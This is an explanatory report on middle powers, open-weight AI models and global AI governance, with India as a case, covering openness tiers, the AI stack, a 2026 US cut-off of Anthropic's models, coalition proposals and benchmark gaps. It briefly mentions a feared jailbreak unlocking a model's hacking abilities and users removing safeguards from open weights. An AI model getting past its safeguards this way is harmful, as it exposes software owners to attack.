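# Middle powers, open-source AI models and global AI governance, with India as a case

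## What middle powers and open models are

In debates about artificial intelligence, a middle power is a state that has international influence but does not host the companies that build the most capable AI models. Nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. Other countries use their models, regulate some of the uses, and buy the chips and cloud services needed to run them, mostly from abroad. An open model is one that its developer lets anyone download, run and change. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open model. Governments have since become keenly interested in whether open models could let them use AI on their own terms and perhaps give them a say in its rules. India is the biggest of these middle powers. It funds open models with public money, and it hosted a global AI summit in February 2026.

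### Who counts as a middle power

The term "middle power" is much older than AI. The Diplomat's *The Emerging Exception* (2025) uses Encyclopedia Britannica's definition of a middle power as a state that ranks below the superpowers and great powers but has real ability to shape international events. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on which states qualify. The debate intensified in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should band together. Cooper revisits the question in light of that speech in *Carney's Davos Address and the (Contested) Re‐Imagining of Middle Powers*.

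Writers on AI use "middle power" more narrowly, and their definitions differ. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), a policy paper that urges middle powers to build on open models, applies the term to states with strong technology sectors that cannot compete at the frontier of model development. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) adds that these countries, though unable to keep up with the United States and China, still aim to influence how AI develops and how governments handle it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model at the point of development. It still has some leverage over how companies deploy the model, through its market, its regional influence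 or its own rule-making.

The choice of definition changes which countries count as middle powers. An earlier usage, which Schwab and colleagues adapt from the analyst Anton Leicht, covered only the "most advanced economies" outside the two leaders. That would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample. The list of twenty includes France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, the United Arab Emirates, Peru and Kenya, and it counts the European Union as one member.

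A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold and tend to base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at 10²⁶ operations. Schwab and colleagues use the same figure, and count a place as hosting no frontier developer if, by outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model at that scale by 30 July 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much. Both thresholds measure training computation rather than capabilities, and both will become outdated.

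Britain shows how much a country's power over AI depends on where developers are headquartered. DeepMind grew out of British research, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Much of its research still happens in London, but its American parent makes the final decisions about what to train and release. Britain therefore has frontier researchers but no frontier developer of its own, and less power over AI than its talent would suggest.

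France has Mistral, which trains and releases its own general-purpose models. Their estimated training compute is below California's threshold, so France still counts as a middle power, as does Canada with its developer Cohere. One larger training run could change France's classification, but it might not immediately give France much more influence over AI.

The United Arab Emirates is also hard to fit into the definitions, but for different reasons. It is building Stargate UAE, which Chatham House expects to be the world's largest data centre, but it depends on American partners, including OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It also has less control over how companies deploy models than its spending suggests. Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions on general-purpose AI in the country, both in the data-protection rules of a Dubai financial zone.

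India is clearly a middle power by position, since no Indian developer has trained a model at frontier scale, but the term's other connotations fit it poorly. India is the world's most populous country and its fifth-largest economy, and its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, prefers to call it "a leading power". NDTV's *Why India Must Applaud*, an Indian commentary on the Davos speech, takes a similar view of India but still sees some use in the coalition. Bhattacharyya (2026), in *India's Role And The Rise Of Emerging Global Powers*, proposes a different term from Carney's. Shah (2026), in *India’s middle-power dilemma*, expects any Indian move towards such a coalition to be slow at best.

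A middle power, defined loosely enough to cover all four cases, is a state with real technological, market or diplomatic weight that does not host the developers of the most capable models. India fits this definition. For any plan that relies on a coalition, whether India will act as one middle power among many matters more than whether it fits the definition.

### How a model comes to have weights

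A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers determine these weights.

Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images or sound. In pre-training, they feed it through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, or a program checks its mathematics and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Finally, the developers build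 the model into a product, such as a chat service with filters and web search. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of that expense goes into producing the weights. Someone who has the weights, the network's design and the code for running it can use the model without anything more from the developer. However, the weights do not include a record of how they were produced or what data was used to train them.

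States that cannot afford pre-training can use two cheaper techniques, fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Ukraine is fine-tuning Google's open-weight Gemma to make its national language model. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes using as few as 1,000 examples. It can spread capabilities cheaply, even from closed models, but only if someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

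### What each kind of release allows

Developers can share a model to varying degrees. In a "Vision on AI openness" of May 2026, the G7's digital ministers sorted open releases into four tiers. The first row of the table covers closed models, and the rows below it cover the four tiers.

| What the developer offers | What others can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access, through an app or a programming interface | Send requests and build products on the answers; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's machines | The weights, the price and the power to change or end the service |
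| Weights available, under a restricted licence | Download, run and adapt the model, within limits on commerce, territory or purpose | Training data, training code and a legal hold over users |
| Open weights, under an open-source licence | The same without those limits, and pass on altered copies | Training data and training code |
| Open source: weights, all code and detailed information about the data | Study how the model came about and, with enough computing power, build something close to it | Only data that it cannot legally or technically share |
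| Open source with open data | Inspect the full training data and repeat the whole process | Nothing of substance |

An open-weight model is ordinarily any model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so the term covers the second row as well as the third. Open-source models in the strict sense start at the fourth row. The Tony Blair Institute and many governments use "open-source AI" more loosely, to mean open-weight models. Meta's Llama 2 and DeepSeek's R1 were released with their weights but without their training data. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, note that critics speak of "open-washing" when a company claims credit for openness but withholds what outsiders would need to check the model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, does release models in full, but they get less attention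 than corporate ones.

How much data a developer must disclose is still disputed. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* grants users the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It requires code and detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself, on the grounds that researchers who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. Smith and colleagues report that opponents disagree because the weights encode statistical properties of the data, which makes the data equivalent to source code in ordinary software. Both sides have a point, and which one matters depends on the user. A ministry that wants a model to handle its own forms can manage with the weights, but it needs more than the weights if it wants to know what the model learned from.

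There is also an economic argument against insisting on full openness. Foster (2025) points out in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that even a partly open release can lower costs, build skills and transfer technology to firms outside the leading companies.

Once copies of a model's weights are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, make anyone install a fix, or stop a determined user from removing the safeguards. This permanence is much of the attraction for a government that fears a foreign supplier might cut it off, but it would also make a dangerous open model hard to withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

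### The AI stack and sovereign AI

A model's weights have to be run on a machine, which itself depends on much else. The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service depends on.

The bottom layer is chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs many of them, and Taiwan, which is on the list of twenty middle powers, manufactures most of the advanced ones. Chips sit in data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Chatham House counts well over 5,000 data centres in the United States and over 400 in China, and compares the EU's €20 billion for public computing with the $500 billion of the American Stargate project. Most users rent this hardware through the cloud, where most countries depend almost entirely on American providers.

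The next layer is data, and a middle power may hold data nobody else has, such as health records, court archives or text in its own languages. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project built one of the largest multilingual data sets for South-East Asia. The models come after the data. Chatham House judges reliance on a foreign open model significantly better than reliance on a foreign closed one, though it is still reliance. The layer above the models consists of tools for training, testing and connecting them. Much of this is free software, and some comes from outside the two leading countries. For example, scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that began in French public research, has been downloaded more than 3.8 billion times. Applications are the top layer. The Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's economic value to arise at this end of the stack, and its whole case for open models depends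 on that forecast.

A choice at one layer can determine choices at others. A free model may run best on one maker's chips or in one company's cloud, so a country adopts the chips or cloud service along with the model. The Tony Blair Institute calls this vertical lock-in and gives the example of Huawei, which has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa. Horizontal lock-in occurs when firms build so many applications around one family of models that leaving it becomes too costly.

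Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. The EU has a more ambitious aim for technological sovereignty, which Wang quotes in the South China Morning Post (June 2026) as "to develop, control and scale" critical technologies. In both cases, sovereignty is a matter of degree. Chatham House concludes that even the United States and China could not be self-sufficient, because the supply chains are too entangled, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers not to attempt self-sufficiency. In practice, governments decide how much sovereignty to seek for each layer of AI. Britain's plan, for instance, divides computing power into capacity that the state owns or allocates, private capacity on British soil, and capacity that foreign partners provide.

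The Tony Blair Institute settles for "sovereign capability", the practical ability to reliably access, adapt and deploy AI while others control the chips, the frontier models and the big clouds. Doing this reliably is difficult. Skilled engineers and a downloaded model help a lot, but a supplier further down the stack can still turn off something a country depends on.

### Four things that "global AI governance" can mean

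A full global governance framework for AI would be a body of rules, standards and institutions that most states accept, including those whose companies build frontier models. No such framework exists yet. People also use "global AI governance" for more modest arrangements, and it helps to ask whom each one can compel.

A binding treaty creates legal duties only for the states that join it, and it binds companies only through those states' laws. The leading example is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, including five from Latin America but none from Africa or South Asia, so India had no part in shaping the text. Schwab and colleagues relay Leicht's objection that no international instrument can bind an American federal government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic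 imperative. If he is right, a treaty among middle powers could govern the use of frontier models on their own territory but not the development of those models.

Voluntary declarations are far more common. They include the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023, the AI Principles of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, and the G7 typology of openness, a self-described "non-binding reference". Nobody can take a government or a company to court for ignoring one, but these declarations do establish vocabulary and expectations. Some practitioners expect voluntary commitments to develop into shared tests and market habits that work much like regulation. Across the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in binding instruments.

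Technical standards specify how to test a model, what to document, or how one program should pass a request to another. A standard has no force until a law cites it or a large buyer writes it into contracts, but it can then constrain a company more tightly than any declaration. Standards can also arise without a committee. Smith and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a free software library for building AI models, whose owners have been able to shape the field's default designs, working methods and benchmarks because so many developers use it.

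International institutions can gather evidence, bring governments together and coordinate testing. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and some governments work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of these institutions can force a developer to hand over a model. Member states would have to grant that power, and they have mostly withheld it from their own testing bodies too. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have set up an AI safety institute or a similar body, but almost none of these bodies has the authority to act on its findings.

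## The proposal, its versions and its premises

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce took an AI model away from its users with a single letter, a power no international institution has. For months, think tanks and summit speakers had been urging middle powers to build, adapt and share open models together, partly to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers and partly to gain a say in global AI rules. They could now cite the letter as an example of the risks of that dependence.

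### The June 2026 cut-off

The letter went to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and concerned its two most capable systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Anthropic had offered Mythos to a select group of users and Fable, which has more safety filters, to the general public. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for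 everybody but kept its other models available.

The government feared that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, might have unlocked Fable's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

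The June letter's legal basis was new. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised industry that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and a bill then before Congress would have extended the controls to remote access. The letter treated remote access as an export anyway. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia to restrict all foreigners, including those from allied countries. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for that. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

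Washington eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos rule. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts that group at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The same day, at the request of two White House offices, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that officials were approving access customer by customer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. OpenAI still objected to the process, complaining among other things that "global partners" would go without the best tools (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*). The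 Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable and Mythos came back the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

Foreign politicians reacted within days, and *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many of their responses. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, accepted that Washington had to take security seriously, but said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut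 down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reports that the same debate had restarted in India. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted middle powers to form an alliance and train their own frontier models. Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire* lists Canada, India, Singapore and Australia as the suggested partners.

### What the members would share

The proposal comes in several versions, which differ mainly in what the countries would jointly own or run. The broadest is from Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. On 29 June, while Fable was still switched off, Surman (2026) called in *Mozilla President* for an open-source coalition of middle powers, with Canada and the EU already leading the way and private companies working alongside them. Its members would back open alternatives throughout the AI stack. Surman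 argues that governments and companies could then own the infrastructure they build on, and that anyone could inspect it, which would make AI safer and its makers more accountable.

The argument that open models can be inspected holds fully only for models that are open-source in the strict sense, and those of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral are only open-weight. Surman's main economic figure, an estimate that open source has created $8.8 trillion in value, is about ordinary software rather than AI models.

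Mozilla has started on the technical side by working with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, on a portable memory, as *Mozilla's open source AI alliance is taking on Big Tech* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports. A chatbot gathers information about a user's preferences and tasks, all of which the user loses on moving to another model. A portable memory would make it easier to leave a supplier. Mozilla has little money by the industry's standards, however. Its foundation had US$1.59 billion in assets at the end of 2024, while OpenAI had raised about US$186 billion by April 2026. Surman is not trying to match that. A later article, *Canada joins the movement to make AI more open source* (Hemmadi, 2026), reports his view that open models are already "capable enough" and that users mostly lack an easy way to get a whole system running.

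The Tony Blair Institute also focuses more on what surrounds the model than on the model itself. It advises governments against training national language models from scratch, because such models soon fall behind the frontier and go out of use. It recommends spending public money on people who can adapt any open model, shared software tools, good data sets, and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) for sectors such as health. To show why the tools need upkeep, it cites Log4j, a small, free logging library whose 2021 flaw put governments and banks around the world at risk. The institute expects this approach to bring some international influence, since middle powers that agree on interoperable standards could pool their purchasing power.

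Countries can also share the computers that run a model, as they already do for Apertus, an open-source language model built in Switzerland. A question to Apertus might go to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway, AI Singapore, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure or Amazon's cloud in Switzerland. A non-profit called the Public AI Inference Utility provides access to the model over the web ("inference" means running a trained model to get answers). *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, presents the arrangement as a way for countries to cooperate without treaties. Open weights make it practical because each host can hold its own copy of the model, so the others could carry on if Amazon had to withdraw.

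Taylor and Tan want to share the training as well. They propose an "Airbus for AI", named after the company that European governments created in the 1970s by pooling money and engineers to compete with Boeing. It would be a laboratory, funded by several states and by companies, that pre-trains a family of open base models and gives them away. Taylor and Tan say, without showing how they reached the figure, that national laboratories and firms such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70 per cent of their pre-training budgets to specialised models and distribution.

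Taylor and Tan's plan addresses only the cost half of the Tony Blair Institute's objection to national models. Sharing the cost makes a model cheaper for each member, but the model still goes out of date. Taylor and Tan named GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as the frontier to catch up with, and by June 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6. An AI Airbus would have to keep up with a frontier that advances several times a year, whereas a new airliner stays current for much longer.

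Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, put a similar idea to India at the February 2026 summit. In an interview with Singh (2026), published as *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*, he argued that India alone cannot match the spending of American and Chinese companies and should pool its money with Brazil, South Korea and France. The plan follows the example of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where many states pay for machines that none would build alone and where India already takes part. Members of a "CERN for AI" would train a model together, and each would then run it under its own control for purposes such as health care and tutoring. The plan does not require them to publish the weights. They could keep the model among themselves and still get the benefits Brakel promises.

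The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is testing joint training through Project Tapestry, which Lagodinsky cited as a pattern for a middle-power alliance. Each site trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the updated weights, so members can pool what the model learns without handing over the data. The AI Alliance says that India, through the developer BharatGen, has committed to anchoring the project. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026) reports a first result on 1 September 2026, with four sites in India, Australia and the United States training models together. The AI Alliance claims no more than a first result, and its stated goal of frontier open models is a much larger undertaking.

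Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, proposes the version that needs the least formal structure. In a summit panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), she described open source as a tool for challengers, as Android was in smartphones. She thinks countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Switzerland, India, Japan and Australia need not form one bloc. They could join ad hoc "coalitions of the willing" and contribute public funding, computing power or data sets to whichever projects suit them. When the moderator asked whether countries would now set themselves apart by how they govern AI, Bouverot answered, "I don't know", and wondered whether start-ups building on open models counts as governance.

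On the same panel, Astha Kapoor of India's Aapti Institute objected to the whole framing. Kapoor worries that talk of openness will persuade poorer countries to treat adopting AI as the solution to their structural problems in health and education. Their people would put their languages online and test models built elsewhere, and the richest firms would then move in to sell to them. This objection applies more strongly to some versions of the proposal than to others. A state that co-owns a training laboratory has some protection against becoming a test bed, but one that only downloads models and supplies data has very little.

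### What Canada and the EU have promised

Surman cites Canada and the EU as proof that the coalition is already forming. Both published their plans about a week before the cut-off, so neither plan was a response to it.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), launched on 4 June (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), makes two commitments in its chapter on open source. Canada will lead a global effort to invest in and sustain open-source AI in the public interest, working with like-minded countries, researchers, companies and civil society. It will also help Canadian researchers, small firms and non-profits adopt open-source AI, and will work towards an inventory and shared library of tools for them. The chapter gives no budget or deadline for either commitment. Other parts of the strategy are much more concrete, with $500 million for a fund that can take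 stakes in technology firms and $700 million for small companies' computing costs. Jaxson Khan, a consultant whom Hemmadi interviewed, found the open-source section thin because it lacks this kind of detail. Khan sees open source as one of three ways to secure Canada's position, along with supporting domestic champions such as Cohere and negotiating continued access to American frontier models.

Canada has the beginnings of a coalition in the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which it launched with Germany in February 2026. The partners plan to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, do joint research and agree on how to evaluate models. Canada wants to bring in more countries. The Government of Canada does not specify that the common models will be open, and it could meet all of the alliance's stated aims with closed models from Cohere.

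The European Commission set out the EU's plan on 3 June in a policy paper, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). Most of the open-source strategy is about software other than AI. Its clearest target is 30 million active users by 2030 for open-source office tools, messaging and secure email. The strategy lists open models among the areas that the Commission might develop further through research funding and public tenders. The list covers model architectures, foundation models and agent software, all subject to "appropriate safeguards", and gives priority to an open software stack for the EU's public AI computing centres.

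EU funding for open source is also modest. The EU has allocated €800 million to it in the current multi-year budget, covering internet technology, chips, cybersecurity and AI projects such as OpenEuroLLM. The Commission admits that this spending has lacked a long-term focus. According to the Commission, the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly proprietary American ones, which is 330 times the entire open-source allocation.

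A separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would have more force because it would be law. It would require public bodies to assess how far each use of cloud computing exposes them to foreign control. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and that the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

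### The five premises

Underneath these plans is a single argument, though few of its advocates set it out in full. It has five premises:

1. Reliance on a few foreign suppliers of AI is a serious risk.
2. Open models are close enough to the frontier to serve as an alternative, and will stay close enough.
3. Building on open models reduces a state's dependence.
4. States that build and share open models gain a say over the rules for AI.
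5. That say can add up to a global governance framework.

The first three premises concern what a state can do for itself, while the fourth and fifth concern what it can get others to do and need a different kind of evidence. A country might run its hospitals on open models for years without any American laboratory or Chinese ministry changing what it does.

The more premises an argument needs, the less likely they are all to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. An advocate who needs only the first three then has a 51 per cent chance of being right about all of them, compared with 33 per cent for one who needs all five.

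| Version | What the members share | How much of the argument it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surman's coalition | Open tools, models and public purchasing | All five, if it is to change whose interests AI serves worldwide |
| Tony Blair Institute's open ecosystems | Tools, data sets, benchmarks, purchasing power | The first three for capability at home; the fourth for influence abroad |
| Hosting in the style of Apertus | Computers that run an open model | The first three |
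| "Airbus for AI" (Taylor and Tan) | A laboratory that trains open models | The first three for autonomy; all five to be a "new multilateralism" |
| "CERN for AI" (Brakel) | Money to train a common model | The first three, with a jointly built model in place of an open one |
| Coalitions of the willing (Bouverot) | Funding, computing power and data, project by project | The first three; Bouverot leaves the fourth open |
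| Project Tapestry | Training, while the data stays at home | The first three |

The second premise means something different in the plans for joint training. Users of existing open models depend on others, at present mostly Chinese companies, to keep publishing good ones, whereas an Airbus or a CERN for AI would need its own members to keep up. The Tony Blair Institute argues that its case holds without this premise, even if the gap between open and closed models widens, because users will always want AI that is efficient and adaptable. That is plausible for translating forms or sorting records, but less so for finding flaws in software, where a defender with a weaker model than the attacker's may lose.

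### How serious the dependence is

The June cut-off settles part of the first premise. It showed that an American administration can bar all foreigners from a frontier model within hours, without new legislation and over the developer's objections, and that the developer will obey. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known this but "never really felt" it.

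OpenAI's case got less attention abroad but may matter more. A government that had contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI, as a precaution against losing one supplier, would have found the newest model from each restricted in the same fortnight, one by order and the other by request. American companies and agencies were also the first to get Mythos back. The exemption of 26 June covered foreigners only if they worked for these organisations or for Anthropic.

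What happened in June is weaker evidence of how much harm an interruption would do. Fable and Mythos were unavailable for less than three weeks, and most customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which ran throughout. American users lost Fable too. The politicians Nolan quotes were alarmed at being exposed, but none of them put a figure on any loss. A long cut-off from every American model and cloud service has not happened, but it would be far worse, especially for the EU, which relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its digital products and services.

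Washington cut off other countries because it feared one model's hacking abilities, not because it wanted anything from them. Using AI as leverage would mean threatening to cut off an ally unless it gave way on an issue such as trade or territory. The June cut-off showed that the United States has the means to do this. Whether an administration would do it is a guess, although the tariffs and the demand for Greenland have made Europeans more willing to believe it. The Government of Canada had warned before the cut-off that dependence on foreign models could create "points of leverage". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab thinks that control over access to models could increase American leverage in the short term but would encourage allies to find other suppliers over time.

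Late or second-class access is the more likely danger. Anthropic has agreed to government testing before release, which gives officials a regular opportunity to ask for delays. Developers were already choosing who got their strongest models first. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use a preview of Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, which left most countries out. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call* (2026), by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, treats selective early access as part of the companies' own strategy, alongside the US government's growing control.

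The first premise is therefore sound, at least for states that want the newest models for security work, but it does not by itself justify choosing open models. An open model on a state's own computers would have kept running on 12 June, but a middle power could also negotiate guaranteed access, fund a domestic AI company, or concentrate on small, efficient models, as Wachter recommends. A state that relies on someone else's open models also faces the risk that the developer may keep its next model closed. The harm would depend on how long the last open model remained good enough.

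## How close open models come to the frontier, and what still depends on others

A downloaded model works just as well after a cut-off. Whether that is good enough depends on how far it trails the best closed models and how fast those models improve. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what testers measure and how.

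### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored as high as the best open-weight model, then counting the time between the two releases. Any single benchmark eventually stops being useful for this, because models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. The non-profit institute Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model at the same time. This puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the ECI.

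On this scale, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, between January and late May 2026. Epoch had measured a three-month lag in October 2025. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored just under 152, a level Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159. The margins of error on these scores overlap, so an average over several models is more reliable than any one pair.

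Open models' four-month lag behind closed models does not quite match their 8-point gap. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The likeliest explanation is that the frontier had recently sped up. The lag is the time since closed models passed the score that open models have now, so a recent jump by the leading models widens the gap in points without lengthening the lag.

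*How far behind are open models?* also notes that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but that it is unclear whether this was the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 did. It adds that the first model to cross a threshold has probably had some luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so this luck may make closed models look further ahead than they are.

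The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a simpler method. The fifth version of its Intelligence Index, launched on 27 October, is a weighted average of nine tests, with office work, coding, science and general ability each getting a quarter of the weight. One of the coding tests measures whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the model's change. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later, according to Artificial Analysis.

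On the previous version of the index, the gap between the best closed and open models was only 3 points. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gives the model 55 points on that version, 9 more than on the new one. The drop reflects changes to the index. Its tests are harder, and those with private questions or answers now carry 60 per cent of the weight. Developers cannot train on unpublished questions, even by accident, so familiarity with the older tests may explain part of the earlier closeness. Harder tests also spread out models that had bunched near the top of the scale. The published scores do not separate these two effects, but either way the older version understated the gap between open and closed models.

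*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) identifies the closed model that Ergo matched as Claude Fable 5, one of the two systems in the June cut-off.

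For particular skills the lag is often longer. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran open models through 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and found them four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured six to ten months. The gap was slightly longer on extended simulated attacks, which require many steps. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

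The choice of tests can greatly change the measured gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a far larger gap for DeepSeek's V4 than the ECI implies. The newsletter Interconnects traces the difference to V4's results on three of CAISI's nine benchmarks, one of which is private. It also criticises both CAISI and Epoch for running models in simple, standardised set-ups.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a mainly English-language suite, with separate tests for other languages. A middle-power government that needs a model to answer farmers in Amharic or Marathi can therefore learn little from a three-month gap in English.

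### Who makes the best open models

The table gives the scores of leading open-weight models in November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models.

| Model | Developer | Country | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 |
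| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | United States | 18 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 13 points ahead of the next open model. Claims that open models are three months behind therefore apply to only one company's product. The other open models form a crowded second tier and are mostly Chinese. On the separate Progress Index, the first twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* are all from Chinese companies. The most capable closed models are American. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and a minimum of four.

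The best open models are nonetheless good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything of economic value in early 2025. By August 2026, its authors judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic had made its fortune. Open models also tend to be cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task.

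So the second premise, that open models are close enough to the frontier to be an alternative, held for much ordinary work in late 2026. It was much weaker for models from middle powers. Mistral's best model scored less than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why the same lag can cost more

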